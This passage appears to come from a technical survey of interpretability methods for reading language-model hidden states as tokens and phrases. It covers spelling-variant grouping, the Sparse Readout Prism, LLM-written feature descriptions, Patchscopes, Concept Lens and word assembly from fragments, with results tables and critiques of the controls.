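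Shared prefixes also cause a problem when comparing two languages. "Photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with the token "photo", so its probability would count for both languages. Wendler and colleagues therefore removed translations that share a first token with the English word. Their description doesn't make clear whether this removed pairs such as "fleur" and "flower". If the filter compared every token in Start(w), it removed this pair because both words can start with "f". If it compared only the first token Llama-2 normally uses for each word, the pair may have remained, and "f" would then count for both languages.

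### Adding up raw scores

Value vectors and sublayer outputs have scores but no meaningful probabilities. One way to combine scores is log-sum-exp, which raises e to the power of each score, adds the results and takes the logarithm:

group score = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ).

If all n variants have the same score s, log-sum-exp gives the group a score of s + ln n. Suppose four spellings of "dog" score 5 each, and the Chinese character for dog, 狗, scores 6. The character ranks first among individual tokens, but the English group ranks above it because four variants add ln 4, or 1.39, for a score of 6.39. Chinese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so a character normally has only one ordinary token. Log-sum-exp therefore gives English an advantage over Chinese whatever the vector represents. The advantage is smaller if the variants' scores differ. For example, a group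 with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gets 5.15.

The extra ln n is an error when the scores come from a value vector, but not when they come from the model's output. At the output, training divides probability among the spellings according to how often each comes next, so adding them gives the right total. Training doesn't divide a value vector's scores this way. The spellings have similar scores because their rows are similar, so each extra spelling enlarges the total. The logit lens at a middle layer has the same problem to some degree, since training never adjusted its probabilities there.

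With log-sum-exp, the order of groups can also depend on the length of the vector, which for a value vector varies with the neuron's activation. Doubling the vector in the example gives each spelling of "dog" a score of 10 and the character a score of 12. The English group now scores 11.39 and ranks below the character, although doubling a vector never changes the order of single tokens.

Taking the highest score in each group avoids this, because doubling the vector doubles every maximum. A word with many spellings still has more chances of a high score, but several spellings with the same score count no more than one. Another option is to average the scores. In one test, He and colleagues score abstention, where the model declines to answer, as the mean over "unknown", "Unknown", "unclear" and "not". Averaging also gives no bonus for the number of spellings, but a single rare spelling can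 lower the result. For example, the average of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is 2.25.

### Grouping by the rows of W_U

Spelling rules cannot group synonyms or translations, and they cannot separate the meanings of a single token, such as the insect and the software fault that share the row for " bug". Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), a method proposed by He and colleagues, aims to solve both problems by looking for directions that many rows of W_U share.

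It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves, where most work with sparse autoencoders uses hidden states collected from text. The rows first go through the same centring and scaling as in the attention-head study by Yamagiwa and colleagues. The autoencoder then has to rebuild each row from a small number of directions, called readout features. In the main dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B there are 65,536 features, and each row may use at most 256. After restoring the original scale, the row of token t is

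u_t = μ + Σᵢ z_t,ᵢ dᵢ + r_t,

where μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, z_t,ᵢ says how much of it the row contains, and r_t is what the features fail to rebuild. Multiplying by the vector h that the lens passes to W_U splits the token's score into three parts:

score(t) = μ · h + Σᵢ z_t,ᵢ (dᵢ · h) + r_t · h.

The first part of the score is an offset that all tokens share. The second is the sum of the feature contributions, each of which can be positive or negative, and the third is the residual. The three add up exactly to the original score, so the split does not change the lens or its ranking. The offset cancels out when one token's score is subtracted from another's.

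The main example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores " bug" 20.37 higher than " insect". The feature contributions account for 20.43 of this and the residual for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects. One of these has "defect", "flaw" and "fault" among its top tokens, together with Chinese and Russian tokens for defect, so it groups words that a spelling rule could not. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for insects support " bug" against " error". This reconstruction is less exact, because the features account for 6.2 of the 7.7 difference.

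Grouping by rows still partly reflects spelling. Another feature in the example has "Beetle", "beet", "Bug" and "buggy" near the top, a mixture of insects, software and similar strings. Others group single capital letters. The figure for the software example omits features associated with capitals, spaces or punctuation, though the printed sum includes them.

The method shows which features support a chosen token, but it does not produce a grouped probability such as the 0.40 for "dog". If " dog" and "dog" both rank high for the same reason, the same features should support both. The alignment dᵢ · h is a single number however many spellings use the feature, so no ln n term is added at this stage. A bias may still enter earlier, because a word with ten spellings gives the autoencoder ten similar rows, which probably makes the word more likely to get its own feature.

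The training also favours English. It draws half of its rows uniformly from the whole vocabulary and half in proportion to how often the model ranks each token highly on English text. An additional penalty for errors in the top token's score also uses English text. The dictionary may therefore represent English rows more accurately than Chinese ones. The main accuracy tests use English prompts, so they cannot show whether it does.

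### How accurate the split is

He and colleagues tested whether the features can reproduce the difference between two tokens' scores without the residual. They count a difference as covered if the reconstruction gives the right token the higher score and its error is less than half the true difference. They compared SRP with six simpler ways of rebuilding rows, including clustering, principal components and a regression on the 128 nearest rows. The next table gives the percentage of differences covered for each of the six models, which include three Qwen3.5 models and two distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

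| Model | SRP | Best simpler method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4 | 66.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0 | 62.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2 | 63.9 | 17.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7 | 64.8 | 12.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6 | 57.9 | 13.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1 | 62.4 | 12.7 |

A tolerance of half the true value is generous, but the median error over all 8,009 differences is only 10.1%, compared with 28.9% for the regression. Coverage also depends on which features are assigned to which rows. It fell below 10% when the researchers shuffled the learned coefficients among the rows of the Qwen models.

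Most failures occur at near ties. The average error stays at roughly 0.7 whether the true difference is large or small, so coverage is 97% for the largest differences and only 23% for the smallest. Near ties are common between spelling variants such as " dog" and "dog", so it helps to check the residual before trying to explain why one variant scored higher than the other.

A dictionary can also rebuild the rows well and still spoil the predictions. In Google's Gemma-4-E2B, the features explain 83% of the variation between rows, but when the researchers replaced W_U with the rebuilt rows, the top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, compared with 90% for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-E2B is not in the table because it applies a further non-linear step to its scores.

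A plot of a few features can identify the main influences on a score, but it leaves out many small ones. Across the six models, it takes a median of 65 to 107 features to reach 80% of the total size of all contributions, while the plots show about half a dozen, sometimes after merging similar ones.

The selected features carry information about meaning. In a test with 20 ambiguous words, the researchers picked eight features for each sense from one set of sentences and used them to identify the sense in new sentences. Accuracy was 89.9% on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 40.8% when they picked features using shuffled labels and 95.8% for a classifier given the whole vector.

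The labels on the features are less certain. One author checked 99 labels from the figures and judged 85 readable, while the other 14 described only the form of the tokens. In 66 cases the label was relevant and the feature's contribution had the right sign. In one mismatch, from a prompt about a jury, a feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raises the score of "guilty". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the same features using only their top 20 tokens, and its majority classification over three runs matched the author's for 81.8% of the features.

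*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* argues that trained auxiliary models such as sparse autoencoders introduce approximation bias and require a lot of computation, so it applies singular value decomposition directly to the feed-forward weights. For W_U, the results of He and colleagues suggest that avoiding training has drawbacks too. Principal components, which come from the same kind of decomposition, covered 25% of the differences with 256 directions. With 1,024 directions they covered 54% on Qwen3.5-2B, but reaching 80% of the total contributions took 337 of those directions, compared with 76 features for SRP. Training the dictionary takes roughly 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, once per model.

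### Different training runs give different groups

Sparse autoencoders start training from random values, so different runs can learn different features. He and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Qwen3.5-2B with the main settings and another three at half the width. For 63 pairs of tokens, such as "bug" and "insect", they collected the top tokens of the features that favour each side of the pair. They then checked how many of the tokens shared by two runs also appeared in the third. The third run recovered 72 to 75% of them, compared with 43 to 49% for a weighted average of the nearest rows.

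That is a favourable measure, because it starts from tokens that two runs have already found. The complete groups overlap much less. Dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in both groups gives an average of 0.21 at the main settings and 0.24 at half the width. Two groups of twenty tokens with seven in common would score 0.21, and roughly two thirds of the tokens in each would be absent from the other. Unrelated groups share almost no tokens, so the agreement is still far above chance.

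The directions also vary between runs. At the main settings, matched features from two runs have an average cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.34, partly because one run may split a feature from another run into several. When up to three features can count as a match, together they contain a median of 83 to 90% of the original feature's top tokens.

A claim that "bug" and "defect" share a feature is therefore safer if it holds in several dictionaries. The number of features a concept has and the exact membership of one group depend more on the particular run. For example, the released dictionary, which used an earlier way of preparing the rows, recovered only 36% of the tokens on which at least two of the three newer runs agreed.

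Within one dictionary, though, the features stay the same when the lens changes. The researchers use this to compare lenses fitted on different languages, which can rank different tokens highest for the same hidden state.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A third approach is to give the list to a language model and ask for a sentence about it. The model can recognise " Dog", "dogs", "hound" and "chien" as related without any rule. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) do this for neurons and for directions from sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states. They apply the final normalisation and W_U to the vector, then give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

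The prompt tells the model that the list may contain unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon, and instructs it to name one theme that the most relevant tokens share. It also instructs the model to ignore, and not mention, whether the words are in several languages. The resulting description leaves out fragments, stray tokens and the language of the list, so it cannot support any claim about the language in which a model works.

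Spelling variants are still a problem because the list is cut to 50 tokens before the model sees it. If each word appears in five spellings, the model gets only ten distinct words. Grouping the vocabulary first and passing on the top 50 groups would be an easy improvement to test. The model also receives the highest and lowest tokens together, which is another weakness. The authors acknowledge that they did not distinguish between the concepts a vector promotes and those it suppresses.

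They evaluated the descriptions in two ways. The input test checks whether a description predicts what activates the neuron or direction, as in the study by Avrahamy and colleagues. Here Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't, and the description passes if the fitting sentences have a higher average activation. If the direction responds to none of the ten sentences, the description fails, so pass rates can be far below 50%.

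The output test measures whether the description predicts how the vector changes the model's writing. The researchers fix the vector's activation at four strengths and let the model continue three short openings, such as "I think", at each strength, which gives twelve texts. They do the same for two randomly chosen directions. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets fits the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

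For comparison, they also tested descriptions based on the texts that activate a direction most strongly, which is the usual method, and descriptions based on both kinds of evidence. The next table gives the pass rates in percent for three sets of sparse autoencoder directions. Most of these figures have 95% margins of 2 to 3 points.

| Directions | Input test: texts | Input test: token list | Input test: both | Output test: texts | Output test: token list | Output test: both |
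|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-2 small, hidden state | 44.4 | 23.7 | 59.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |

A token list is a poor guide to what activates these directions, as expected, since W_U describes the model's output. The output test results are more surprising. In the paper's main experiments, on other sets of directions and neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from token lists did better on this test than descriptions from activating texts. In the three sets shown here, which come from the appendix, the token list is ahead only for the feed-forward directions of GPT-2. In the other two it is slightly behind, by less than the margin of error. The advantage of token lists for predicting output therefore seems to depend on the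 model and the kind of vector.

A manual comparison of the two kinds of description covered 100 directions in Gemma 2 and used only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the token list gave a more general version of the same concept, in another 23% the two complemented each other, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In one complementary pair, the input description refers to political events and milestones and the output description to days, weeks and months, so either alone would be misleading.

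The main advantage of the token list is that it takes little computation. For all feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2 2B, the authors estimate that it needs about 140 times less than collecting activating texts, even from a small sample. It can also suggest inputs when no activating text is known. The authors took 1,850 directions that had never responded to the text in a public database and built prompts from their token lists and from related descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the directions from hidden states, but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the start-of-text marker and a single token from the list. Such short prompts are unusual inputs for any model, so a control with randomly chosen tokens would help to show how much of this success is due to the lists.

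### Filters on published lists

Several of the lists discussed so far, including the ten hand-picked ones from GPT-2, were published only after some selection. Selection is reasonable because full lists are tedious to read, especially when they rank pairs of tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends the projection from value vectors to other weights by rewriting the model's inner products as inner products over the vocabulary. Attention compares two vectors by an inner product, so its strongest associations become pairs of tokens. If each word has four spellings, one association between two words can take up sixteen places in the list.

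Merging variants is relatively harmless if the published list gives the size of each group, but deleting tokens is riskier. If a researcher removes 12 fragments from a top 30 and refills the list from lower ranks, the list extends to rank 42 or beyond, and readers can no longer see that two fifths of the original top 30 were fragments. People will probably find patterns more often in the filtered list, but the same may be true for random vectors, so a fair comparison has to filter their lists in the same way.

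Filters by script or dictionary need the most care. Suppose the top ten tokens are six English, three Chinese and one Russian. A filter that keeps only unaccented Latin letters, perhaps added to remove symbols and broken bytes, would replace the Chinese and Russian tokens with lower-ranked ones in Latin script. Most of the ten would then probably be English, but a count of the languages would reflect the filter rather than the model.

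## Decoding a vector into a string of several tokens

Grouping and filtering a list of tokens cannot produce a word that the vocabulary lacks. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, give the example of the name "Layla", which their tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". A model about to write the name has to start with "L", and "ay" only becomes likely once "L" is in the text, so just before the name the logit lens may show "L" and neither of the other pieces. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, so it could list all three. They would still be ranked by score among pieces of other words, with nothing to show that they belong together.

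Adding up the rows of the pieces doesn't solve this. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Scoring every possible string is also impractical, because the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3 can form about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens. A decoder therefore has to search, normally using a language model to choose which strings to consider. The language model may add a word that the vector did not contain.

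### Continuing from an intermediate state

The simplest decoder extends the logit lens. It takes a text and a layer as input, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and apply the lens to the chosen layer's hidden state at the last position.
2. Pick a token from the resulting probabilities, for example the top one.
3. Add the token to the text, run the model again and read the same layer at the new last position.
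4. Repeat until the word ends.

In an output string such as "L" + "ay" + "la", only "L" comes from the original vector. In step 3 the model computes a new hidden state from the extended text, so any other vector with "L" as its top token would have led to the same continuation. As with the earlier check on first pieces, the later tokens can help identify the word or its language, but they are not evidence that the original state already represented "Layla".

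Future Lens, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts later tokens from a single hidden state instead. The simplest decoder of this kind uses a separate linear map for each distance k:

scores for the token k positions ahead = W_U norm(A_k h + b_k).

Training fits A_k and b_k to a corpus, much as for the tuned lens. The input is one vector, and the output is one token list per future position. No token from one list is added to the text before the next list is computed, so the first token cannot influence the second.

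Separate token lists for each position don't show which tokens go together. If a state is compatible with both "New York" and "Los Angeles", the top tokens of the first two lists could combine into "New Angeles". The maps that produce these lists also learn which tokens usually follow one another, so a decoder could produce "York" from a state that represents only "New". A fair baseline would predict the second token from the first by frequency alone, and only the improvement over that baseline counts as information in the vector.

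### Asking the model to restate a vector

In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), the researcher runs the model on the source text and saves one hidden-state vector. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder and replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved one. The text the model generates next is the decoded string, which can have any length. The method needs no training.

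Mehta and colleagues use a prompt designed to elicit repetition. The English version is "In English:" followed by identical placeholders separated by commas. If every placeholder contains the vector for "Layla", the natural continuation is another "Layla". SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) also has a model describe its own hidden states in words.

The inserted vector is only one influence on how the model continues the second prompt. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong et al., 2026) showed that familiar word associations can override the information in the vector. For instance, if a text described a blue banana, a decoder asked for the fruit's colour might still write "yellow".

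The decoder can also make the opposite error and fail to write a word that the vector may well contain. In the Qwen3.5 family, Mehta and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model did worse on their repetition test than the pattern across sizes predicted. They inspected samples of Gujarati and Odia words by hand. For nearly half of the Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, the 4B model had at some layer written reasoning text or instructions that were not in the prompt. The 2B model never did this. About 90% of its outputs followed the repetition pattern, compared with about 65% for the 4B model. The samples were small, but they show that decoding can fail because of the kind of text the decoder tends to generate.

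### Why long strings lose

Decoders that generate text token by token need a way to compare strings of different lengths. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a decoder gives "L" a probability of 0.5, "ay" 0.9 after "L", and "la" 0.9 after "Lay". "Layla" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, so it ranks below " Anna", a single token with a probability of 0.42.

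Multiplying the token probabilities is correct for predicting what the model will write next. A tokenizer with a single token for "Layla" should also give that token about 0.405. But 0.42 and 0.405 are not yet comparable, because 0.42 also covers longer words that begin with " Anna", such as "Annabel". Each number must also be multiplied by the probability that the word ends there. If that probability is 0.85 for "Anna" and 0.98 for "Layla", the results are 0.357 and 0.397, and "Layla" ranks first.

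If the question is what a vector represents, a small product is harder to interpret. Each further piece adds another factor below one, and at a middle layer these factors are not calibrated. The usual correction divides the logarithm of the probability by a power of the number of tokens, n:

S = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n^α.

With α = 0 this is the ordinary product, and with α = 1 it is the average per token, which Gong and colleagues use for one of their baselines. The next table shows S converted back to a probability scale. It also includes an invented five-token string whose first token has a probability of 0.1 and whose other four have 0.99 each.

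| String | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Layla", three tokens | 0.405 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| " Anna", one token | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Five-token string | 0.096 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Full averaging puts "Layla" first, but it also puts the five-token string ahead of " Anna", although the model would write that string less than one time in ten. Averaging helps any string with a predictable ending, including characters that the tokenizer splits into bytes, since the first byte often makes the second nearly certain. It can therefore favour languages that the vocabulary covers badly, while the plain product favours words that are single tokens. An α of 0.5 gives a reasonable order in this example, but nothing in the model determines the value, so a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can choose which string ranks first.

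Another correction divides the string's probability by its probability when the decoder gets a neutral vector. This removes strings that the decoder tends to write anyway, but it inflates the ratios of rare ones. A string that rises from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand has a ratio of 100,000, while "Layla" would have a ratio of only 4,050 if its neutral probability were 0.0001. Setting a minimum probability excludes the worst cases but adds another arbitrary threshold.

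### Comparing whole phrases by direction

Concept Lens, by Gong and colleagues, takes a prompt, a hidden state h from that prompt and an existing token-level lens. It proposes phrases and then scores them, without using the product.

The search starts each phrase with a token from the top 100 of the lens's list. It takes up to 60 of these tokens, with no more than 20 each from ranks 1–20, 21–50 and 51–100. The model then rereads the source prompt inside a fixed sentence about the concept a model would think of, and completes each phrase to at most four tokens. The search keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.

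To score a candidate C, the method places it in a different text, an instruction to remember the concept followed by "The capital of France is Paris", and records the hidden states on that sentence. Since the rest of the text is always the same, differences between these states must come from the candidate. The method subtracts the average state at each position and combines the results into one weighted average, v_C. The weights come from 300 single-token words, for which the lens already has directions. Positions whose states align better with these directions get more weight.

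If v_C and h come from different layers, a regression finds the vector at h's layer that has the most similar effect on the final layer. With the Jacobian lens, the scores are then

score(C) = m · unit(norm(J v_C)) · norm(J h) for a phrase, and

score(t) = m · unit(u_t) · norm(J h) for a single token t.

Here "unit" scales a vector to length one, and m is the median length of the rows of W_U. The output is a single ranking of phrases and tokens. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

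The number of tokens no longer reduces the score, but phrases may now have an advantage over single tokens. In a later test, Gong and colleagues ranked the correct phrase among at most 50 candidates and then added the whole vocabulary as competitors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correct phrase was in the top ten in 71.1% of cases both times, and the largest drop in any model was 4.6 points. Perhaps few tokens described those states better than the phrase did, or phrases might score higher only because v_C comes from hidden states, as h does, while a token's vector is a row of W_U. Scoring unrelated phrases against the same states would show which explanation is right. The search also deletes any candidate that forms the start of a longer one, so "New York" would disappear if "New York City" were on the list.

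### Results on 2,400 riddles

The main test uses 1,200 pairs of incomplete sentences like the one about gravity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote them from concepts, relations and answers that the researchers supplied. Each describes a concept without naming it and leaves a property of that concept to be filled in. The concepts' names are two to four tokens long in every model's vocabulary. About 37% of the names are single words, such as "blackmail", and the rest are phrases.

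A result counts as a success if the concept is in the top ten at any layer within a preset range of 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model. The researchers compare a version of their method that uses the Jacobian lens with one that uses R-lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues. R-lens changes how the lens traces effects back through the layers and gives better readouts in early layers.

They also compare it with Template Lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Template Lens stores a direction for each phrase on a fixed list. To build one, a researcher collects texts (200 in this comparison) that would naturally continue with the phrase. The direction is the average hidden state at the end of those texts minus the average for all phrases, adjusted for how the states vary. The next table gives percentages of the 2,400 sentences.

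| Model | Proposed (Jacobian lens) | In top ten (Jacobian lens) | In top ten (R-lens) | In top ten (Template Lens) | In top ten if supplied (Jacobian lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 |

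The average success rate is 36.6% with the Jacobian lens, 54.5% with R-lens and 21.7% with Template Lens. Most failures happen because the search never produces the concept as a candidate. When the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, the success rate with the Jacobian lens rose to between 80% and 99%.

Template Lens loses mainly because its list is too short. Even with 38,400 phrases, the list contains only 25.7% of the concepts. When a concept is on the list, Template Lens ranks it in the top ten in 77 to 91% of cases. Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens does so in 76 to 93% of the cases in which it proposes the concept, and Template Lens has the higher rate in three of the five models. These rates cover different sets of concepts, and Template Lens may have the easier ones because its list favours common expressions. But Template Lens ranks each phrase against 38,400 others,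 while Concept Lens ranks each candidate against at most 25. This difference in the number of candidates also affects the test with supplied concepts, so the higher rates of Concept Lens there don't prove that its scoring is better.

The clearest advantage of Concept Lens is that it is quick to prepare. Given an existing lens, preparing it for Qwen3.6-27B takes at most 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Template Lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for generating texts. Oracle Lens, from the same paper as Template Lens, trains a separate model to write phrases from an inserted hidden state. Gong and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer. They compared the methods on the only layer of Qwen3.6-27B that has a public Oracle Lens. Oracle Lens mentioned the concept in 2.2% of cases, and Concept Lens found it in 1.1% with the Jacobian lens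 and 2.8% with R-lens. These rates are too low to tell the methods apart. The layer lies just before the range where the first tokens of the concepts usually become readable.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Gong and colleagues turned 1,518 of the sentences into questions or instructions that end with a request for the answer only. The Jacobian lens then succeeded in 43 to 56% of cases on Gemma-3-12B, depending on the wording, but in only 0.3 to 4.2% on Qwen3-14B, even though the descriptions, concepts and answers were the same. They suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. If so, a phrase missing from the readout could reflect a real difference in the computation, but its absence does not show that the model lacks the concept.

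### Was the string in the vector?

The proposal step of Concept Lens takes the source prompt as input, so it can solve the riddle without any hidden state. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right phrase in 89.9% of cases. Without a first token from the lens, the search still proposed the correct concept in 43 to 71% of cases. This unguided search found the correct concept more often than the search guided by the Jacobian lens in four of the five models, but less often than the search guided by R-lens in four of the five. Finding the right phrase among the candidates is therefore weak evidence about the vector. The evidence has to come from the scores, because the scoring step receives information about the source prompt only through h.

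The obvious control is to change the vector and keep everything else fixed. Substituting an average hidden state shows what the decoder writes when the vector has no particular content. A random vector of the same length does too, but the decoder may produce nonsense just because the vector is so unlike a normal state. A hidden state from another text is a stricter control because it is a normal state with the wrong content. The decoder should then rarely produce the target string and should express the other text's concept instead.

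Gong and colleagues ran this last control on their pairs of sentences, which prompt for the same property of two different concepts. They changed only h and kept the candidates and their vectors the same. They also compared their scores with a method that uses no hidden state and ranks phrases by their average log probability as continuations of the text. The next table gives the percentage of concepts that reached the top ten when ranked against the whole vocabulary. The two experiments use different subsets of the sentences.

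| Model | Swap test: own state | Swap test: partner's state | Text test: Concept Lens (R-lens) | Text test: probability from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 | 0.7 | 98.3 | 70.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.0 | 3.8 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.9 | 10.1 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.9 | 3.6 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5 | 3.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

The swap shows that the ranking depends on the hidden state. It covers only 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs per model, because the search had to have proposed both concepts. The researchers also chose a layer that gave a clear signal. The swap gives little information about how precisely the state identifies a concept. Among at most 50 candidates, the correct one came first in only 5 to 13% of cases. A state that represented something like "astronomy and gravity" would be enough to put "black hole" well ahead of an unrelated partner.

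In the other experiment, ranking phrases by their probability given the text works almost as well as ranking them by the vector in the three largest models. This is despite the vector's advantage in scoring, which counts its best rank over dozens of layers, while the text gives only one ranking. On Qwen3-14B, ranking by the text puts the correct phrase first more often (32.7% of cases against 20.1%). For these models, someone who wants to guess the unstated concept hardly needs the hidden state. The reason to use it is to find out whether the model represents the concept at a particular layer.

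A smaller test used 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token. When the models' states were scored against the fixed vectors for each phrase, the right concept scored higher for both members of 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. A method that uses only the first token cannot separate any of the pairs. The later tokens of a phrase therefore do affect its score, although at least 11 pairs remained unresolved in every model.

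The strongest evidence that the hidden states contain the concepts comes from changing those states. In each trial, the researchers removed the direction of the sentence's own concept from the hidden state and added that of its partner. The partner's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 2 to 5% for random directions of the same size. Removal is more informative than addition, because adding a direction could steer the model even if the original concept had never been in the state. When the researchers only removed the concept's direction, the correct answer stayed in the top ten in just 30 to 43% of trials. It stayed there in 90 to 97% of trials with random directions, but the researchers added those directions without removing any, and removing a random direction would be a better comparison.

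These controls matter most for the striking examples. Llama-3.1-8B answers "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicts itself. Concept Lens ranks "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" highly for the consistent one. A model that had read the puzzles supplied these phrases, so only the difference in score is evidence about the hidden state. A single pair of puzzles provides no error rate to compare that difference with.

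### How models assemble words from fragments

Decoding a whole word from one vector works only if the model gathers the word's pieces in one place. Gong and colleagues tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in all five vocabularies. They forced each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the pieces with the sentence about France. They then compared this vector with the Jacobian lens's directions for the 500 whole words. The most similar direction was the correct word's in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. Using only the first piece gave 29 to 58%, and averaging the two pieces gave 23 to 67%.

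After reading the two pieces, the models represent "airport" much as they would represent the single token. All 500 words are common enough to have their own token, so the models had already learned each one as a unit. The test cannot show how well the models combine the pieces of a rare name that the tokenizer always splits, because such a name has no direction of its own to compare with.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) studied words without a token of their own. According to Mehta and colleagues, its procedure runs the model on the pieces of each corpus word missing from the vocabulary and saves the hidden state at the last piece after every layer. Each state in turn then replaces the placeholders in the repetition prompt. If the output begins with the complete word with the state from any layer, the word counts as part of the model's "inner lexicon", a set of words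 it can represent beyond those in the vocabulary.

A state that represented only the last piece would make the model repeat "la". To write "Layla", the model needs information about the two earlier pieces, which could come from a single representation of the name or from a record of the last three tokens. Invented words help to separate these explanations, since a record of recent tokens should work as well for them as for real ones. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al., 2024) reports that at the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the individual tokens fades quickly in the early layers. If that information fades while the word can still be decoded, a record of tokens becomes a less plausible explanation.

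Mehta and colleagues extended the repetition test from whole words to every run of neighbouring pieces within a word. In their main example, "Lay" can be decoded at the token "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" at the token "la" after the fifth. They found that prefixes typically appear before the full word in several languages, including English and Gujarati, and concluded that models build words up gradually.

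Part of this order is unavoidable because the model processes tokens from left to right and has no access to "la" when it processes "ay". The difference in depth is informative, since a longer string does not necessarily need more layers. But the order does not prove that the model uses "Lay" to build "Layla", because it could assemble the name directly from the three tokens. Removing the representation of "Lay" and checking whether "Layla" still forms would test this.

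Mehta and colleagues build on this finding with FragMend, a method that adds the decodable words and pieces to the vocabulary as new tokens. It calculates a new token's input and output vectors from the hidden state at the earliest layer where decoding worked, then trains them further on a small amount of text. An earlier method from Kaplan and colleagues does the same with whole words only. If the hidden states contain the information the model needs about a word, the model should still be able to answer questions about text in which one new token replaces several old ones. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers per question.

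| Language | Original vocabulary | Whole words added | Words and pieces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |

The model keeps most of its ability with whole words. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, vectors derived from hidden states score around 20 points higher than simpler starting points, such as the average of the pieces. This supports the view that the states contain more than a list of pieces, but the further training makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the states.

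Pieces work less well than whole words. Mehta and colleagues call the loss from adding them minor, which fits their topic classification results. Gujarati lost less than a point there compared with adding only whole words, and Odia and Burmese lost 3 to 4. But on the reading test, Odia and Burmese lost another 10 to 11 points. One reason may be that unrelated words share pieces, as with "str". The piece "the" has a different hidden state in "they" than in "either", and FragMend can use only one of them. New tokens can also break up words that the old vocabulary handled better. If "development" is split into "deve", "lop" and "ment", adding "elop" can change the split to "de", "v", "elop" and "ment". Dropping all new pieces shorter than three characters improved accuracy by up to 15 points.

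The repetition test also has limits as a measure of the inner lexicon. In languages with little training text, at least a third of the candidate words failed it, even though each had occurred at least five times in the corpus. Smaller models failed on more words. Some of these words may have no assembled representation, and for others the model may not have followed the prompt. Either way, a decoder of this type will miss more words in Odia or Burmese than in English, so a count of decoded words by language would overstate the model's English bias.

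## Which languages a vocabulary can show

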